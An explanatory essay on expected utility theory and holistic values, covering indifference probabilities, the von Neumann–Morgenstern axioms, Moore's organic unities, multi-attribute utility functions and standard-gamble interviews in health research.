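# Indifference probabilities and holistic values: does utility theory apply to goals that are not money and do not divide into parts?

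## Indifference probabilities and the theorem built on them

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when the results are uncertain. Each possible result is assigned a number, called its utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by the probability of that result, and under the theory one should choose the option with the highest expected utility. Philosophers mostly discuss it as a theory of how people should decide, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that economists often use it to describe how people do decide.

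The standard way to assign a utility to an outcome is to ask a person to compare it with gambles. Suppose she ranks the outcome between a better one and a worse one. At some probability, she should be indifferent between having the middle outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the better one with that probability and the worse one otherwise. This probability is her *indifference probability* for the middle outcome. When the other two are the best and worst outcomes under consideration, it serves as the middle outcome's utility.

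Someone who wants money can usually name an indifference probability. But many people have ideals about wholes, such as a life, a friendship or a culture, and the value of such a whole does not seem to be the sum of the values its parts would have alone. One may doubt whether a person with these *holistic* values can name an indifference probability, or whether one even exists for her. If none exists, the theory has no utilities to average, and the best-known argument for it does not apply to her. Whether the doubt is justified depends on how utility is measured and what the measurement assumes.

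### From money to outcomes of any kind

The theory did begin with money. Buchak's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* starts with the 1654 letters in which Blaise Pascal and Pierre Fermat discussed how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game. Pascal valued each player's position at its average payout. As a general rule, this gives an implausible value for the St. Petersburg lottery, which pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each prize adds 50 cents to the average, so the average is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much for a ticket. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people should instead average the utility of their total wealth, and that this utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, so an extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich.

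Bernoulli used one utility function for everybody, and it covered only wealth. The natural next step was to give each person her own function, covering anything she might care about. But people cannot reliably identify such a function by introspection, and in the early twentieth century Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" doubted that there was anything to identify. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* reconstructs their challenge. A person who picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk has shown an order of preference. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit that order, but so do 100, 0 and −8. If people have only an order of preference, an average of utilities is an average of arbitrary numbers.

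Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 that a person's choices between gambles show more than how that person ranks the outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version of this idea in their 1944 book on game theory, and modern expected utility theory is largely based on their version. Their result is a *representation theorem*, a proof that if preferences meet certain axioms, some utility function describes them.

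### Four lives and four axioms

Suppose that an agent cares most about two things, a calling and a family, and thinks that they belong together. Let W be a life with both, C a life with only the calling, F a life with only the family, and N a life with neither. She likes W best, then F, then C, then N.

In this theory, an *outcome* is a complete description of what results, including everything the agent cares about. So C is a whole life with a calling and no family, and with whatever freedom or loneliness that brings. Buchak finds this usage in Leonard Savage's 1954 work. Carlsmith's *On expected utility* (2022) goes further and treats entire worlds as outcomes.

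Outcomes need such full descriptions because thin ones can make consistent preferences look contradictory. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an exercise about Maurice, who would choose Rome over the mountains because mountains frighten him, home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and the mountains over home because staying home would be cowardly. If there are only three outcomes, his preferences are circular. But staying home is cowardly after turning down the mountains and not after turning down Rome. Once the descriptions include this difference, there are more than three outcomes and no circle. Carlsmith accepts this treatment but sees the danger that enough redescription can make any series of foolish trades look sensible. His test is whether the person cares about the difference that the new description draws.

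A *lottery* is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Write pX + (1 − p)Y for the lottery that gives X with probability p and Y otherwise, X ≻ Y for "the agent prefers X to Y", and X ∼ Y for "the agent is indifferent between X and Y". An outcome for certain counts as a lottery too, and X, Y and Z below can be lotteries of any kind. The axioms are these:

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. In symbols, X ≻ Y, or Y ≻ X, or X ∼ Y.
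- *Transitivity*: if X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, then X ≻ Z, and likewise for indifference.
- *Continuity*: a good enough chance of the best offsets a small enough chance of the worst. If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, neither of them 0 or 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change their order. For any p above 0, X ≻ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z.

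*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists a fifth, reduction, under which an agent is indifferent between two lotteries that give the same outcomes with the same overall probabilities, even if one runs in several stages. Other presentations omit it and treat a lottery in stages as identical to its one-stage equivalent.

Applied to the four lives, continuity means that there is some risk of N small enough that the agent would accept it for a chance at W rather than settle for F. A coin toss illustrates independence. Suppose the agent gets N on heads and her choice of F or C on tails. Carlsmith defends the axiom by arguing that it should not matter whether she chooses before or after the toss. She gets N on heads whichever she chooses, so if she would choose F after the coin lands tails, she has no reason to choose C beforehand.

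### How the numbers arise

If the best outcome, W, has utility 1 and the worst, N, has utility 0, the utility of each outcome in between is its indifference probability. For example, if the agent is indifferent between C for certain and a 30% chance of W (otherwise N), and between F for certain and a 40% chance of W (otherwise N), then C has utility 0.3 and F has utility 0.4.

| Outcome | What it contains | Utility |
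|---|---|---|
| W | calling and family | 1 |
| F | family alone | 0.4 |
| C | calling alone | 0.3 |
| N | neither | 0 |

It is not obvious that such probabilities must exist. Carlsmith leaves this short step out of the proof, but much of the trouble with holistic values starts there. We can imagine a dial that sets the chance of W, with N as the only other outcome. At 0 the agent gets N, which she likes less than C, and at 1 she gets W, which she likes more.

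Independence guarantees that turning the dial up always makes the lottery better. A lottery with a 40% chance of W and one with a 30% chance can be lined up so that both give W in 30% of cases and both give N in 60%. They differ only in the remaining 10%, where the first gives W and the second gives N. She prefers W to N, so she must prefer the 40% lottery. The settings at which she would rather have C therefore all lie at the bottom of the dial, and p\* is the top of that range.

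At p\* itself, she prefers neither C nor the gamble. If she preferred C, then by continuity some mixture of the gamble with W would still be worse than C. But that mixture would have a chance of W above p\*, where she no longer prefers C. If she preferred the gamble, then by continuity some mixture of it with N would still be better than C. That mixture would have a chance of W below p\*, so the range in which she prefers C would have ended sooner. By completeness, she is therefore indifferent at p\*. Without completeness, she might instead find the two options incomparable.

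Independence also makes the indifference probability unique. If she were indifferent between C and a 30% chance of W, and also between C and a 35% chance of W, transitivity would make her indifferent between the two chances, which the dial argument ruled out.

With the numbers in place, the agent can evaluate lotteries that she has never thought about. Offer her a fair coin toss between C and F. She is indifferent between C and a 30% chance of W, so independence lets her swap one for the other inside the toss, and she can swap F for a 40% chance of W in the same way. She now faces a lottery in two stages, which amounts to a single chance of W:

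0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.35

A gamble with a 40% chance of W and otherwise N scores 0.40, so she should take it over the coin toss. This may surprise her, since the toss guarantees her either a calling or a family, while the gamble has a 60% chance of leaving her with neither. She can prefer the toss without violating the axioms, but only if she changes one of her two indifference judgements.

Her ranking alone would not have settled the choice. The utilities 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0 put W, F, C and N in the same order, but they give the coin toss a score of 0.85, and it wins easily. Her answers about odds rule out this second set of numbers, which is how von Neumann and Morgenstern replied to the ordinalists.

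According to the theorem, an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a *utility function*, an assignment of numbers to outcomes whose probability-weighted average ranks lotteries as the agent does. The construction shows that preferences satisfying the axioms have such a function. Conversely, anyone who maximises such an average obeys all the axioms, so an agent who breaks even one has no such function.

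The zero and the unit are conventions, as they are for a thermometer. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and 20 is 68, so the fact that 20 is double 10 has no significance. If we multiply the agent's utilities by 100 and add 20, N, C, F and W become 20, 50, 60 and 120. Every comparison between lotteries stays the same, and so do the ratios between gaps. The step from F to W is six times the step from C to F on both scales. The outcomes at the ends of the scale are not special either. If a life better than W becomes possible, and she is indifferent between W for certain and an 80% chance of that life (otherwise N), then its utility on the original scale is 1/0.8, or 1.25.

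The method may seem circular, because it finds the agent's utilities by assuming that she averages them. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* replies that the method uses the principle in reverse, to infer desires from choices, and that measuring anything we can't observe directly relies on some such assumption. It also points out that the method can fail. An agent could prefer b to c and c to a, yet prefer c to every lottery between a and b, so that no probability of getting b would make her indifferent between the lottery and c.

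### A single scale as a conclusion

Utility theory began with money, but the construction above does not need it. None of the four lives has a price, no axiom mentions an amount of anything, and the only numbers used were probabilities. One contributor to an online discussion argued instead that the theory makes perfect sense only when the utility function measures some real quantity in the world, and that economists, who had money as that quantity, never asked what happens without one. But in Buchak's history, von Neumann and Morgenstern are the ones who made it practical to apply a utility function to any outcome. Money does make the questions easier. People are used to trading it at odds, it comes in amounts as small as one likes, and few people mind whether they got a given dollar by luck. These facts help the axioms fit, and they may not hold for a calling or a family.

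In another online exchange, a critic objected that the axioms assume everything reduces to "a unitary 'utility'", so anyone whose values do not reduce in this way has a problem with the theory. Someone replied that none of the four axioms relies on that assumption, and that the theorem proves from them that an agent has a single scale. The critic conceded this but objected that anyone who accepts the axioms must then accept the single scale too. The other party agreed, and added that a person who finds the conclusion false of herself can work out which axiom she rejects. The critic guessed that it would be continuity.

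The reply is logically correct, but it understates what the axioms require. Completeness and continuity do not refer to a scale, but together they require that, for any better, middle and worse outcome, there are odds at which the agent would trade the middle outcome for a gamble between the other two. A person who thinks her ideals do not reduce to one quantity may be denying this. The amended objection is the useful one because it gives her something definite to do.

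### What the numbers mean

The agent's utility for F is 0.4. This does not mean that a life with a family and no calling would make her 40% as happy as a life with both, or that it would go 40% as well for her. *VNM expected utility theory*, an online essay on the theorem (the initials stand for von Neumann and Morgenstern), lists the common misreadings. The numbers describe decisions, not well-being. They apply to whole outcomes, so 0.3 is the utility of the life C, not the value of the calling within it. They also cannot be compared between people. If a second agent also gives F a utility of 0.4, each agent has set their own best and worst outcomes at 1 and 0, and the theorem does not show that the distance from worst to best is the same for both.

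The same essay warns against saying that an agent sacrifices her utility for somebody else. If she would give up her calling so that her brother could follow his, her concern for him is already part of the outcomes and has shaped her indifference probabilities. She may give up comfort or welfare, but as long as she chooses what she prefers, she does not give up utility in this sense.

The agent's indifference probability for C reflects both how good she thinks C is and how much she dislikes staking it, without separating the two. In the essay's example, a person declines to stake $100 on a 10% chance of $1,000, which means only that her utility for $100 exceeds a tenth of her utility for $1,000 plus nine tenths of her utility for nothing. Similarly, a cautious woman who admired a life like C no more than the agent does might still require a 50% chance of W before she would gamble C away,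 so her indifference probability would be 0.5.

Wedgwood's *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* describes two views of what a utility function measures. On the formalist or operational view, the real facts are the agent's rankings, and the utility function redescribes them in a convenient form. On the realist or substantive view, she prefers some things more strongly than others as a matter of psychological fact, and the numbers measure that strength. For example, the gap from F to W is six times the gap from C to F. A formalist takes this to mean only that she would be indifferent between F for certain and a one-in-seven chance of W with C otherwise, while a realist takes it to mean that she wants the step from F to W six times as much as the step from C to F. An encyclopedia entry, *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern*, firmly takes the cautious view that the sizes of the numbers are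 meaningful only for the probabilities in lotteries.

Buchak separates the question of whether preferences define utility or merely help us discover it from the question of whether utility is psychologically real. Functionalists, for instance, hold that utility is real even though it consists partly in its role in preference.

The two readings differ when the agent, after long thought, has no indifference probability for C. On the formalist reading, she then has no utility function of the kind the theorem describes, because having one just is having preferences that meet the axioms. A realist can answer that her preferences may still have definite strengths, even though the theorem does not prove it in her case. Wedgwood thinks that something like this failure of measurement is normal. Four outcomes already generate infinitely many lotteries, and completeness requires an attitude to every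 pair of them. He doubts that a finite mind could have so many attitudes, let alone that rationality could demand them. Some defenders of the theory therefore require only that the preferences she does have could be extended to a complete set without incoherence.

The realist's answer, however, conflicts with the argument by which the theorem supports the theory. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives that argument in steps: rational preferences satisfy the axioms; preferences that satisfy the axioms have a function whose average they follow; that function is the agent's true utility function; so a rational agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. Someone who holds that an agent without indifference probabilities still has utilities has given up the first step in that agent's case, and needs some other reason to think that the agent ought to average them.

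A holistic ideal might interfere with the construction in several places. The agent may deny that a calling and a family have separate worths that add up to the worth of W, although the steps above never add the score of C to the score of F. The probability she gives may depend on how the question is asked. Across a wide range of chances of W, she may prefer neither the gamble nor C without being indifferent between them. Her ideal may include something she would not risk for any gain at any odds, in which case continuity fails. The chance itself may matter to her, if a family staked on a lottery is not quite the family she valued, and *VNM expected utility theory* notes that the proof works only if the source of the randomness doesn't matter to the agent. If she gives up an axiom for any of these reasons, she has to face the coherence arguments, which purport to show that people like her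 will choose plans that are worse by their own standards.

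## Values that belong to wholes

For the agent with the four possible lives, a life with both a calling and a family has a utility of 1, while the utilities of a calling alone and a family alone add up to only 0.7. Philosophers have argued for over a century about whether a whole can be worth more than its parts, and decision analysts have ways to write down a utility function for someone who thinks it can. Holism by itself does not stop such a person from having utilities, but it makes them harder to find, because the more a life's value depends on how its features combine, the more gambles the person has to consider.

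### Moore's organic unities

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. He called a whole *organic* when the two differ. By value he meant intrinsic value, which a thing has in itself and not because of its effects. He thought the difference could be immense in either direction. Two good things may form a whole far better than their sum, and two bad things may form a whole far worse than theirs.

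Moore's example is the awareness of something beautiful. A beautiful object that nobody perceives has little or no value. Consciousness alone does not seem to have much value either, because we are conscious whenever we are aware of anything, and some of that awareness is worthless even when nothing is wrong with its object. Yet being conscious of a beautiful object is very good. He concluded that this value cannot come from adding the value of consciousness to the value of the object.

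He insisted that each part keeps the value it had outside the whole. A part that is worthless alone is still worthless in a valuable whole, just as each stone in a pair is still only one stone. He also distinguished parts from means. Suppose the agent had a dull job only to support her family. If she inherited enough money, she could quit and her family life would be just as good, so the job is a means. The family is a part of W, the life with both, and not a means to it, because without the family she would have C, a different life.

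The encyclopedia entry *Organic Unities* gives further examples. An ugly patch of colour can make a painting more beautiful. Some philosophers hold that a life whose days get steadily better is better than one whose days get steadily worse, even if the value of the days adds up to the same total. Others hold that a varied life is better than one that repeats the same good day. Moore thought that punishing a wrongdoer could improve matters even though the punishment is painful, because wickedness followed by suffering makes a less bad whole than wickedness alone.

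### Parts that change their value

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, in *Are there organic unities?* (2003), explains such cases differently. He thinks a part's intrinsic value can change with its context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* notes that on his view a part's value can even change from good to bad.

Fletcher (2010), in *Brown and Moore’s Value Invariabilism vs Dancy’s Variabilism*, puts numbers on the disagreement. A man, A, enjoys believing that another man, B, admires him. Most people think that this pleasure is worth more if B really does admire him. Moore has to give the pleasure the same value in every case, so he puts the difference into the whole:

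| B's real attitude to A | A's pleasure | B's attitude | Sum | Value of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admiration | +5 | +5 | +10 | +20 |
| Indifference | +5 | 0 | +5 | +3 |
| Loathing | +5 | −5 | 0 | −10 |

Dancy can say instead that the pleasure itself is worth +5 when B admires A and −5 when B loathes him.

Campbell Brown defended Moore in *Two Kinds of Holism about Values* (2007), partly by arguing that Dancy's view needlessly gives the pleasure several values, one when we consider it alone and others when we consider it as part of something larger. Fletcher replies that Moore must evaluate a separate whole for each attitude B might have in order to match our judgements, and that there will be as many of these wholes as Dancy has values.

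Dancy's view also raises a question, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value*. When someone enjoys another person's pain, why should the pleasure turn bad, rather than the pain become worse? Moore does not have to choose, since he puts the badness in the combination.

For someone choosing between gambles, however, the dispute makes no difference. Hurka (1998), in *Two Kinds of Organic Unity*, shows that the two approaches can always agree about a situation's overall value. To illustrate, suppose the agent's utilities are amounts of value. On Moore's approach, the calling contributes 0.3, the family contributes 0.4, and their combination adds 0.3 that belongs to neither. On Dancy's approach, the calling might be worth 0.6 when combined with a family, with the family still worth 0.4, or the calling might stay at 0.3 while the family rises to 0.7. Each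 version gives W a total of 1, so none of them changes what she should choose.

### Gambling on a longer life

In *Value Holism*, Chappell (2011) uses gambles to argue for holism about whole lives. He opposes atomists, who think that what a moment contributes to a life depends only on what that moment is like in itself. Atomists usually add up the moments, so they count a life with twice as many equally good years as twice as good.

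Chappell thinks that a 25-year-old should prefer dying at 75 to an even chance of living to 125 or dying immediately. If living to 125 has utility 1 and dying immediately has utility 0, this preference gives dying at 75 a utility above 0.5. An atomist who simply adds up years would give it exactly 0.5, because 50 more years are half of 100, and so should be indifferent.

Adding up years can also overvalue a short life. Someone with one year left may not have time to achieve anything of great value, while twenty years would be enough to raise a family. Chappell says that such a person might reasonably risk instant death for a less than 1 in 20 chance of getting the twenty years. If we give the twenty years utility 1 and instant death utility 0, the single year has a utility below the 0.05 we would get by adding up years.

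| Choice | Utility of the certain option if years add up | Utility on Chappell's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 50 more years, or a gamble between 100 more and none | 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| 1 more year, or a gamble between 20 and none | 0.05 | below 0.05 |

In both cases, Chappell gives only a bound on the indifference probability. The von Neumann–Morgenstern method requires an exact value, and "above 0.5" could mean 0.51 or 0.95. But a bound is enough to settle many choices. If the 25-year-old should refuse an even chance of living to 125, he should also refuse a 40% chance. Chappell reaches these bounds by thinking about lives as wholes, so holism does not prevent people from having preferences about odds.

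Chappell denies that the first preference is merely risk aversion. He thinks an extra hundred years is not twice as good as an extra fifty. A formalist about utility cannot make this distinction, because either reason would put the utility of dying at 75 above 0.5. Chappell needs something closer to the realist reading, on which we can judge how good the lives are before we consider any gamble.

Chappell credits Dan Halliday with the suggestion that an atomist could try to fit these judgements by adding up the square roots of the moments' values, which favours spreading a fixed amount of welfare over more time. This does not help with the 25-year-old, because the square roots for a hundred equally good years still add up to twice as much as those for fifty.

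Taking the square root of the total would help with the 50 years, giving them a utility of about 0.71, but it gives the single year about 0.22, and Chappell's judgement requires less than 0.05. To fit both cases, the atomist needs a curve that rises slowly at first, then steeply, then flattens out. Such a curve exists, so the two gambles rule out the simple sum over years but not every formula that starts from the values of moments.

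Chappell objects to all such formulas because the value of an event can depend on what else the life contains. The value of having a child, for example, may depend on whether the person has already achieved something similar, which scoring each moment in isolation would miss. He would instead ask someone how they would most like their life as a whole to go. The goals they could achieve in a hundred years may matter more to them than those that would need a second hundred, even if the later years would be just as pleasant.

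An experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, which Chappell discusses, suggests that people do sometimes judge experiences as wholes. Subjects held their hands in very cold water for sixty seconds. A longer trial added thirty seconds, during which the water slowly warmed but remained unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, most subjects chose the longer one. Kahneman's group considered this a mistake, reasoning that more pain can only make an episode worse. Chappell would accept the subjects' judgment that the milder ending made the experience less unpleasant overall. The choices alone cannot settle who is right, because subjects who forgot how bad the first minute was might choose the same way.

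### The case against organic unities

Some philosophers think that the supposed organic unities are ordinary sums whose parts we have misidentified. In the case of the repetitive life, they point out that lack of variety causes boredom. If the days become dull, the parts are worse and we do not need an extra value for the whole. A defender of organic unities will reply that the example stipulates equally good days, but a sceptic can doubt that our intuitions respect the stipulation.

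Malicious pleasure is harder to explain away. Pleasure seems good and suffering bad, so adding their values implies that things are better when somebody enjoys another person's suffering than when nobody does. Few people believe this, which is why Moore treated malicious pleasure as an organic unity.

Michael Zimmerman discusses this case in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*. He agrees that pleasure at another's pain is plausibly evil. Defenders of organic unities would say that the whole has, in his word, "inverted" the goodness of its part, but Zimmerman denies that the part was good. He thinks the state of John's being pleased is too incomplete to have a value, because it leaves out what John is pleased about. He calls such states *evaluatively inadequate*. John's being pleased at Mary's pain can have a value, and that value is bad from the start.

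Defenders of sums have another reason to choose the parts carefully, since adding overlapping parts counts the same good more than once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a whole made of three independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30, which add up to 60. The three pairs of these goods are also parts of the whole, worth 30, 40 and 50, and including them raises the total to 180. To avoid this, some philosophers say that only certain parts have *basic* intrinsic value and that we should add up only those.

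In the case of the four lives, the sceptic argues that "having a calling" is an incomplete description, because pursuing a calling alone and pursuing it alongside a family are different goods. The agent may value the first at 0.3 and the second at 0.6. With a family worth 0.4, W is then an ordinary sum. The textbook chapter *Separability* suggests a similar move. If someone prefers steady pleasure to fluctuating pleasure, a list of her daily pleasures leaves out her basic desire for steadiness. Likewise, we could add "having both together" to the agent's list and give it a weight of 0.3.

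This restores the sum, but she can never vary the third item while holding the other two fixed, because any life with a calling and a family also has the combination of the two. The third item's weight is just whatever brings W up to 1. If we may choose the parts after we know the values of the wholes, we can describe almost any preferences as a sum, but the description does not help us predict her choices. The sceptics may still be right about which things have intrinsic value. The useful question for utility theory is whether her utilities add up over features that we have listed in advance.

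### Adding over chances and adding over parts

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that, for anyone who obeys its axioms, a whole such as the life W has a utility. The theorem neither assumes nor implies that this utility is a sum of separate scores for the parts of W, though the two claims are easy to confuse.

The confusion is understandable because expected utility is itself a sum. *Separability* points out that anyone who maximises it must treat different states of the world as separable, meaning that an outcome's contribution in one state cannot depend on what would have happened in another. If the agent tosses a coin for W or N, the value of getting W on heads does not depend on the prize for tails.

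The parts of a life occur together, so a calling and a family can enrich or spoil each other. The possible results of a lottery cannot affect each other in this way, because only one of them occurs. Someone can therefore accept the independence axiom for lotteries and also agree with Moore that the value of a life need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, unless being the prize in a lottery changes what a life is worth to her.

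### The test for additivity

Decision analysts study such preferences in *multi-attribute utility theory*. An attribute is a feature that the agent cares about, such as the size or price of a flat. The classic treatment, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), sets out several ways to build the utility of a whole from information about its attributes. Each way requires a different kind of independence between the attributes.

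Let c be 1 for a life with a calling and 0 for a life without one, and let f do the same for a family. The agent's utilities then follow the formula

u = 0.3c + 0.4f + 0.3cf

The last term is 0 unless both c and f are 1. A calling raises her utility by 0.3 if she has no family (from 0 to 0.3) and by 0.6 if she has one (from 0.4 to 1).

An *additive* utility function scores each attribute separately and adds the scores, with no term for combinations of attributes. For this to work, an agent must care only about her chance of getting each attribute, and not about which attributes come together. Keeney and Raiffa call this condition *additive independence*.

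We can test for additivity by offering the agent two coin tosses. One gives W on heads and N on tails, and the other gives C on heads and F on tails. Both offer a 50% chance of a calling and a 50% chance of a family, so an additive agent must be indifferent between them, whatever her weights. Our agent prefers the first toss, which is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.50 to her, while the toss between C and F is worth 0.35, as before.

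One coin toss gives an agent both a calling and a family or neither, and another guarantees her exactly one of them. She prefers the first if the two are worth more to her together, and the second if she thinks either one is enough for a good life. A preference in either direction shows that her utility is not additive, and she does not have to state any indifference probabilities.

The test examines her utility function, not her theory of value. A cautious person might believe that the goodness of a life is exactly the sum of the goodness of its calling and the goodness of its family, and still prefer the toss that guarantees her at least one of them. Her utility function would then fail the test even though she agrees with the atomists.

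The agent's ranking of the four lives would not have revealed any of this, because weights of 0.3 for a calling and 0.4 for a family, with no term for the combination, also produce the order W, F, C, N. For rankings, *Separability* gives a different condition, from a theorem Gérard Debreu proved in 1960. If an agent has a complete and transitive ranking and cares about at least three attributes, we can represent that ranking by a sum of scores if and only if it is *strongly separable*. This means that when two options share some attributes, their ranking does not depend on what those shared attributes are. (With infinitely many combinations, the theorem requires a further technical condition.)

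The chapter illustrates this with flats. Suppose that at £500 a month someone prefers a central flat of 50 square metres to a beach flat of 40, but at £400 prefers the beach flat. Both flats cost the same in each comparison, yet changing that shared price reverses the preference. No sum of scores for size, location and price can produce this pattern. The pattern is consistent with always preferring a cheaper flat when size and location are fixed, so checking one attribute at a time may not reveal the problem.

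Weirich (2015), in a chapter also called *Separability*, explains that people look for separable attributes because they make choices easier. If a diner likes cheese in a sandwich whatever the meat, he can decide about the cheese without thinking about the meat. But Weirich warns against judging a part in isolation. We may prefer less pepper to more when we taste it alone, yet prefer two dashes to one on either of the salads on offer. Asking the agent how much she would like a calling by itself could mislead us in the same way.

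### Multiplying instead of adding

If the agent fails the test, we do not have to give up on formulas. A *multiplicative* utility function allows attributes to reinforce one another, or to substitute for one another, by a fixed rule. With a weight w for each attribute and a constant k for all of them, it has the form

1 + ku = (1 + kw₁x₁)(1 + kw₂x₂) … (1 + kwₙxₙ)

Here x₁ is the level of the first attribute, from 0 at its worst to 1 at its best, and the other levels are defined the same way. The weights determine k, because the best outcome must have utility 1. If the weights add up to less than 1, k is positive and the attributes reinforce one another. If they add up to more than 1, k is negative and each attribute matters less when the agent has the others. If they add up to exactly 1, k is 0 and the formula reduces to the additive one.

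The agent's weights are 0.3 and 0.4, and k is 2.5, so her function becomes

1 + 2.5u = (1 + 0.75c)(1 + f)

For W, the right-hand side is 1.75 × 2 = 3.5, which gives a utility of 1. For C it is 1.75, which gives a utility of 0.3, and for F it is 2, which gives a utility of 0.4. A short formula captures her preferences even though she values the combination holistically.

The multiplicative form requires *mutual utility independence*, which means that the agent's preferences between lotteries over any group of attributes do not depend on the levels at which the other attributes are fixed. Someone who would accept a gamble over her income when healthy but refuse the same gamble when ill violates this condition.

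The multiplicative form also requires all the attributes to interact in the same direction, because a single constant, k, governs every interaction. This is a serious restriction for someone with holistic values. A calling and a family may reinforce each other, while a second demanding calling would compete with the first. No multiplicative function with positive weights can represent both interactions.

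A *multilinear* function can. It has a separate term for each attribute, for each pair, for each group of three, and so on up to the whole set. For three attributes it is

u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₁₂x₁x₂ + w₁₃x₁x₃ + w₂₃x₂x₃ + w₁₂₃x₁x₂x₃

The terms for pairs and larger groups can be positive or negative, so some combinations can help and others hurt. Keeney and Raiffa's condition is weaker here, because each single attribute must be utility independent of the others but groups of attributes need not be.

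When a feature is simply present or absent, lotteries over it differ only in the chance of having it. The condition then rules out wanting the feature in some circumstances and wanting to avoid it in others. Dancy's reversals, in which something good becomes bad in a new context, violate the condition. We can still write the utilities of an agent with such reversals in multilinear form, because with yes-or-no features the form has as many coefficients as there are wholes. The formula fits any holist, but only because it is another way of listing the utility of every whole.

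### How many gambles holism requires

The difference between these forms grows with the number of features. If the agent cares about ten yes-or-no features instead of two, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible wholes. The best and worst have utilities 1 and 0 by convention, which leaves 1,022 utilities to determine.

| Form | Numbers to find for ten features | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 9 | no interaction |
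| Multiplicative | 10 | one rule for all interactions |
| Multilinear or no formula | 1,022 | any interaction |

An additive function has ten weights that add up to 1, so nine of them determine the tenth. A multiplicative function needs all ten, and they determine k. If no formula restricts how the features combine, an interviewer has to ask the agent about 1,022 gambles. At two minutes each, that would take 34 hours, and every further feature would roughly double the time.

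Assuming that features interact only in pairs is a compromise between asking 10 questions and asking 1,022. There are then 10 weights and 45 pair terms, and all 55 must add up to 1, so an interviewer needs 54 numbers. With pair terms, a calling and a family can be worth more together than the sum of their separate values, and two callings can be worth less. The method fails if the agent's ideal requires three or more things at once, such as a friendship that is valuable only if it is honest, lasting and mutual.

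These counts describe how hard it is to discover a utility function, and an agent could have 1,022 definite utilities that nobody has measured. But the counts also make it less plausible that a real person has that many. *Separability* observes that additivity makes an agent's psychology much simpler. Someone who follows a rule can work out the value of a life she has never considered, but someone who judges every whole afresh may have no settled attitude to most of the 1,022.

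### The Health Utilities Index

Health economists have used a multiplicative function on a large scale. The Health Utilities Index Mark 3 describes a person's health by eight attributes: vision, hearing, speech, ambulation (the ability to walk), dexterity, emotion, cognition and pain. Five of them have six levels and three have five, which makes 972,000 possible health states, too many to ask about separately.

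David Feeny, William Furlong, George Torrance and colleagues published the scoring function in 2002. They interviewed a random sample of residents of Hamilton, Ontario, who rated health states on a scale resembling a thermometer and also answered standard gambles. The resulting function is

u = 1.371 × (b₁ × b₂ × … × b₈) − 0.371

Each b is a multiplier for the person's level on one attribute, equal to 1 at the best level and smaller at worse ones. Full health therefore scores 1, and the scale puts death at 0. The worst state scores −0.36, so some states rank as worse than death. The function uses only 37 multipliers and one constant to cover all 972,000 states.

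The index shows why adding would not work. The multipliers for being unable to see and being unable to hear are both 0.61. Either condition alone gives a score of about 0.47, a loss of 0.53. If the losses added up, someone with both conditions and no other health problem would score −0.07, which is worse than death. The multiplicative function gives 0.14. As with the agent's calling and family, each ability adds more when the other is present. Restoring someone's hearing raises the score by 0.53 if they can see, but by only 0.33 if they cannot.

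To check the function, Feeny and colleagues compared its scores for 73 health states with utilities that a separate survey had measured directly. The agreement was 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that a simple formula can approximate a population's average answers about health. It is weaker evidence about any one person, for whom the attributes may interact in other ways. People's answers to standard gambles also have biases.

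The index is also holistic only within a moment. To evaluate a treatment, economists usually multiply the score for each health state by the number of years a patient spends in it, then add up the results to get quality-adjusted life years. Fifty years in full health then count for 50, and so does an even chance of a hundred such years or none. Without a further adjustment for time or risk, this method gives dying at 75 the same value as the gamble that Chappell thinks a 25-year-old should refuse.

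## What happens when people are asked for indifference probabilities

Health researchers have asked for indifference probabilities over things other than money more often than anyone else. They want a utility for each state of health so that they can compare treatments, and scoring systems such as the Health Utilities Index are based on the answers. Most people name a probability when asked, but it changes with the form of the question. The usual interview also has no way to record that someone could not decide.

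### A standard gamble interview

In health research, a *standard gamble* offers the respondent a choice between living in a described state of health for certain and a gamble that gives full health with probability p and death otherwise. The interviewer changes p until the respondent is indifferent.

*Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma* describes such an interview with patients. Each patient first marked every health state on a 100-millimetre line from the worst imaginable health to perfect health. The interviewer then used a "chance board", starting with a 100% chance of perfect health, then a 0% chance, and continuing to alternate between high and low chances, which researchers call the ping-pong method. Some interviewers also show the risk as a picture. The software in *Cognitive impairment and preferences for current health* displayed a grid of 100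 faces and blackened a share of them equal to the chance of dying.

Other interviewers move the probability in one direction only. In *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place*, the interviewer practised with the example of blindness, then started each patient at a 100% chance of her best outcome and lowered it until she switched to the certain option. The outcomes included good and bad surgical results as well as death. If an interviewer questioned the agent with the four lives in the same way, the agent would take the gamble on W at 35%, be indifferent at 30%, and keep C at 25%.

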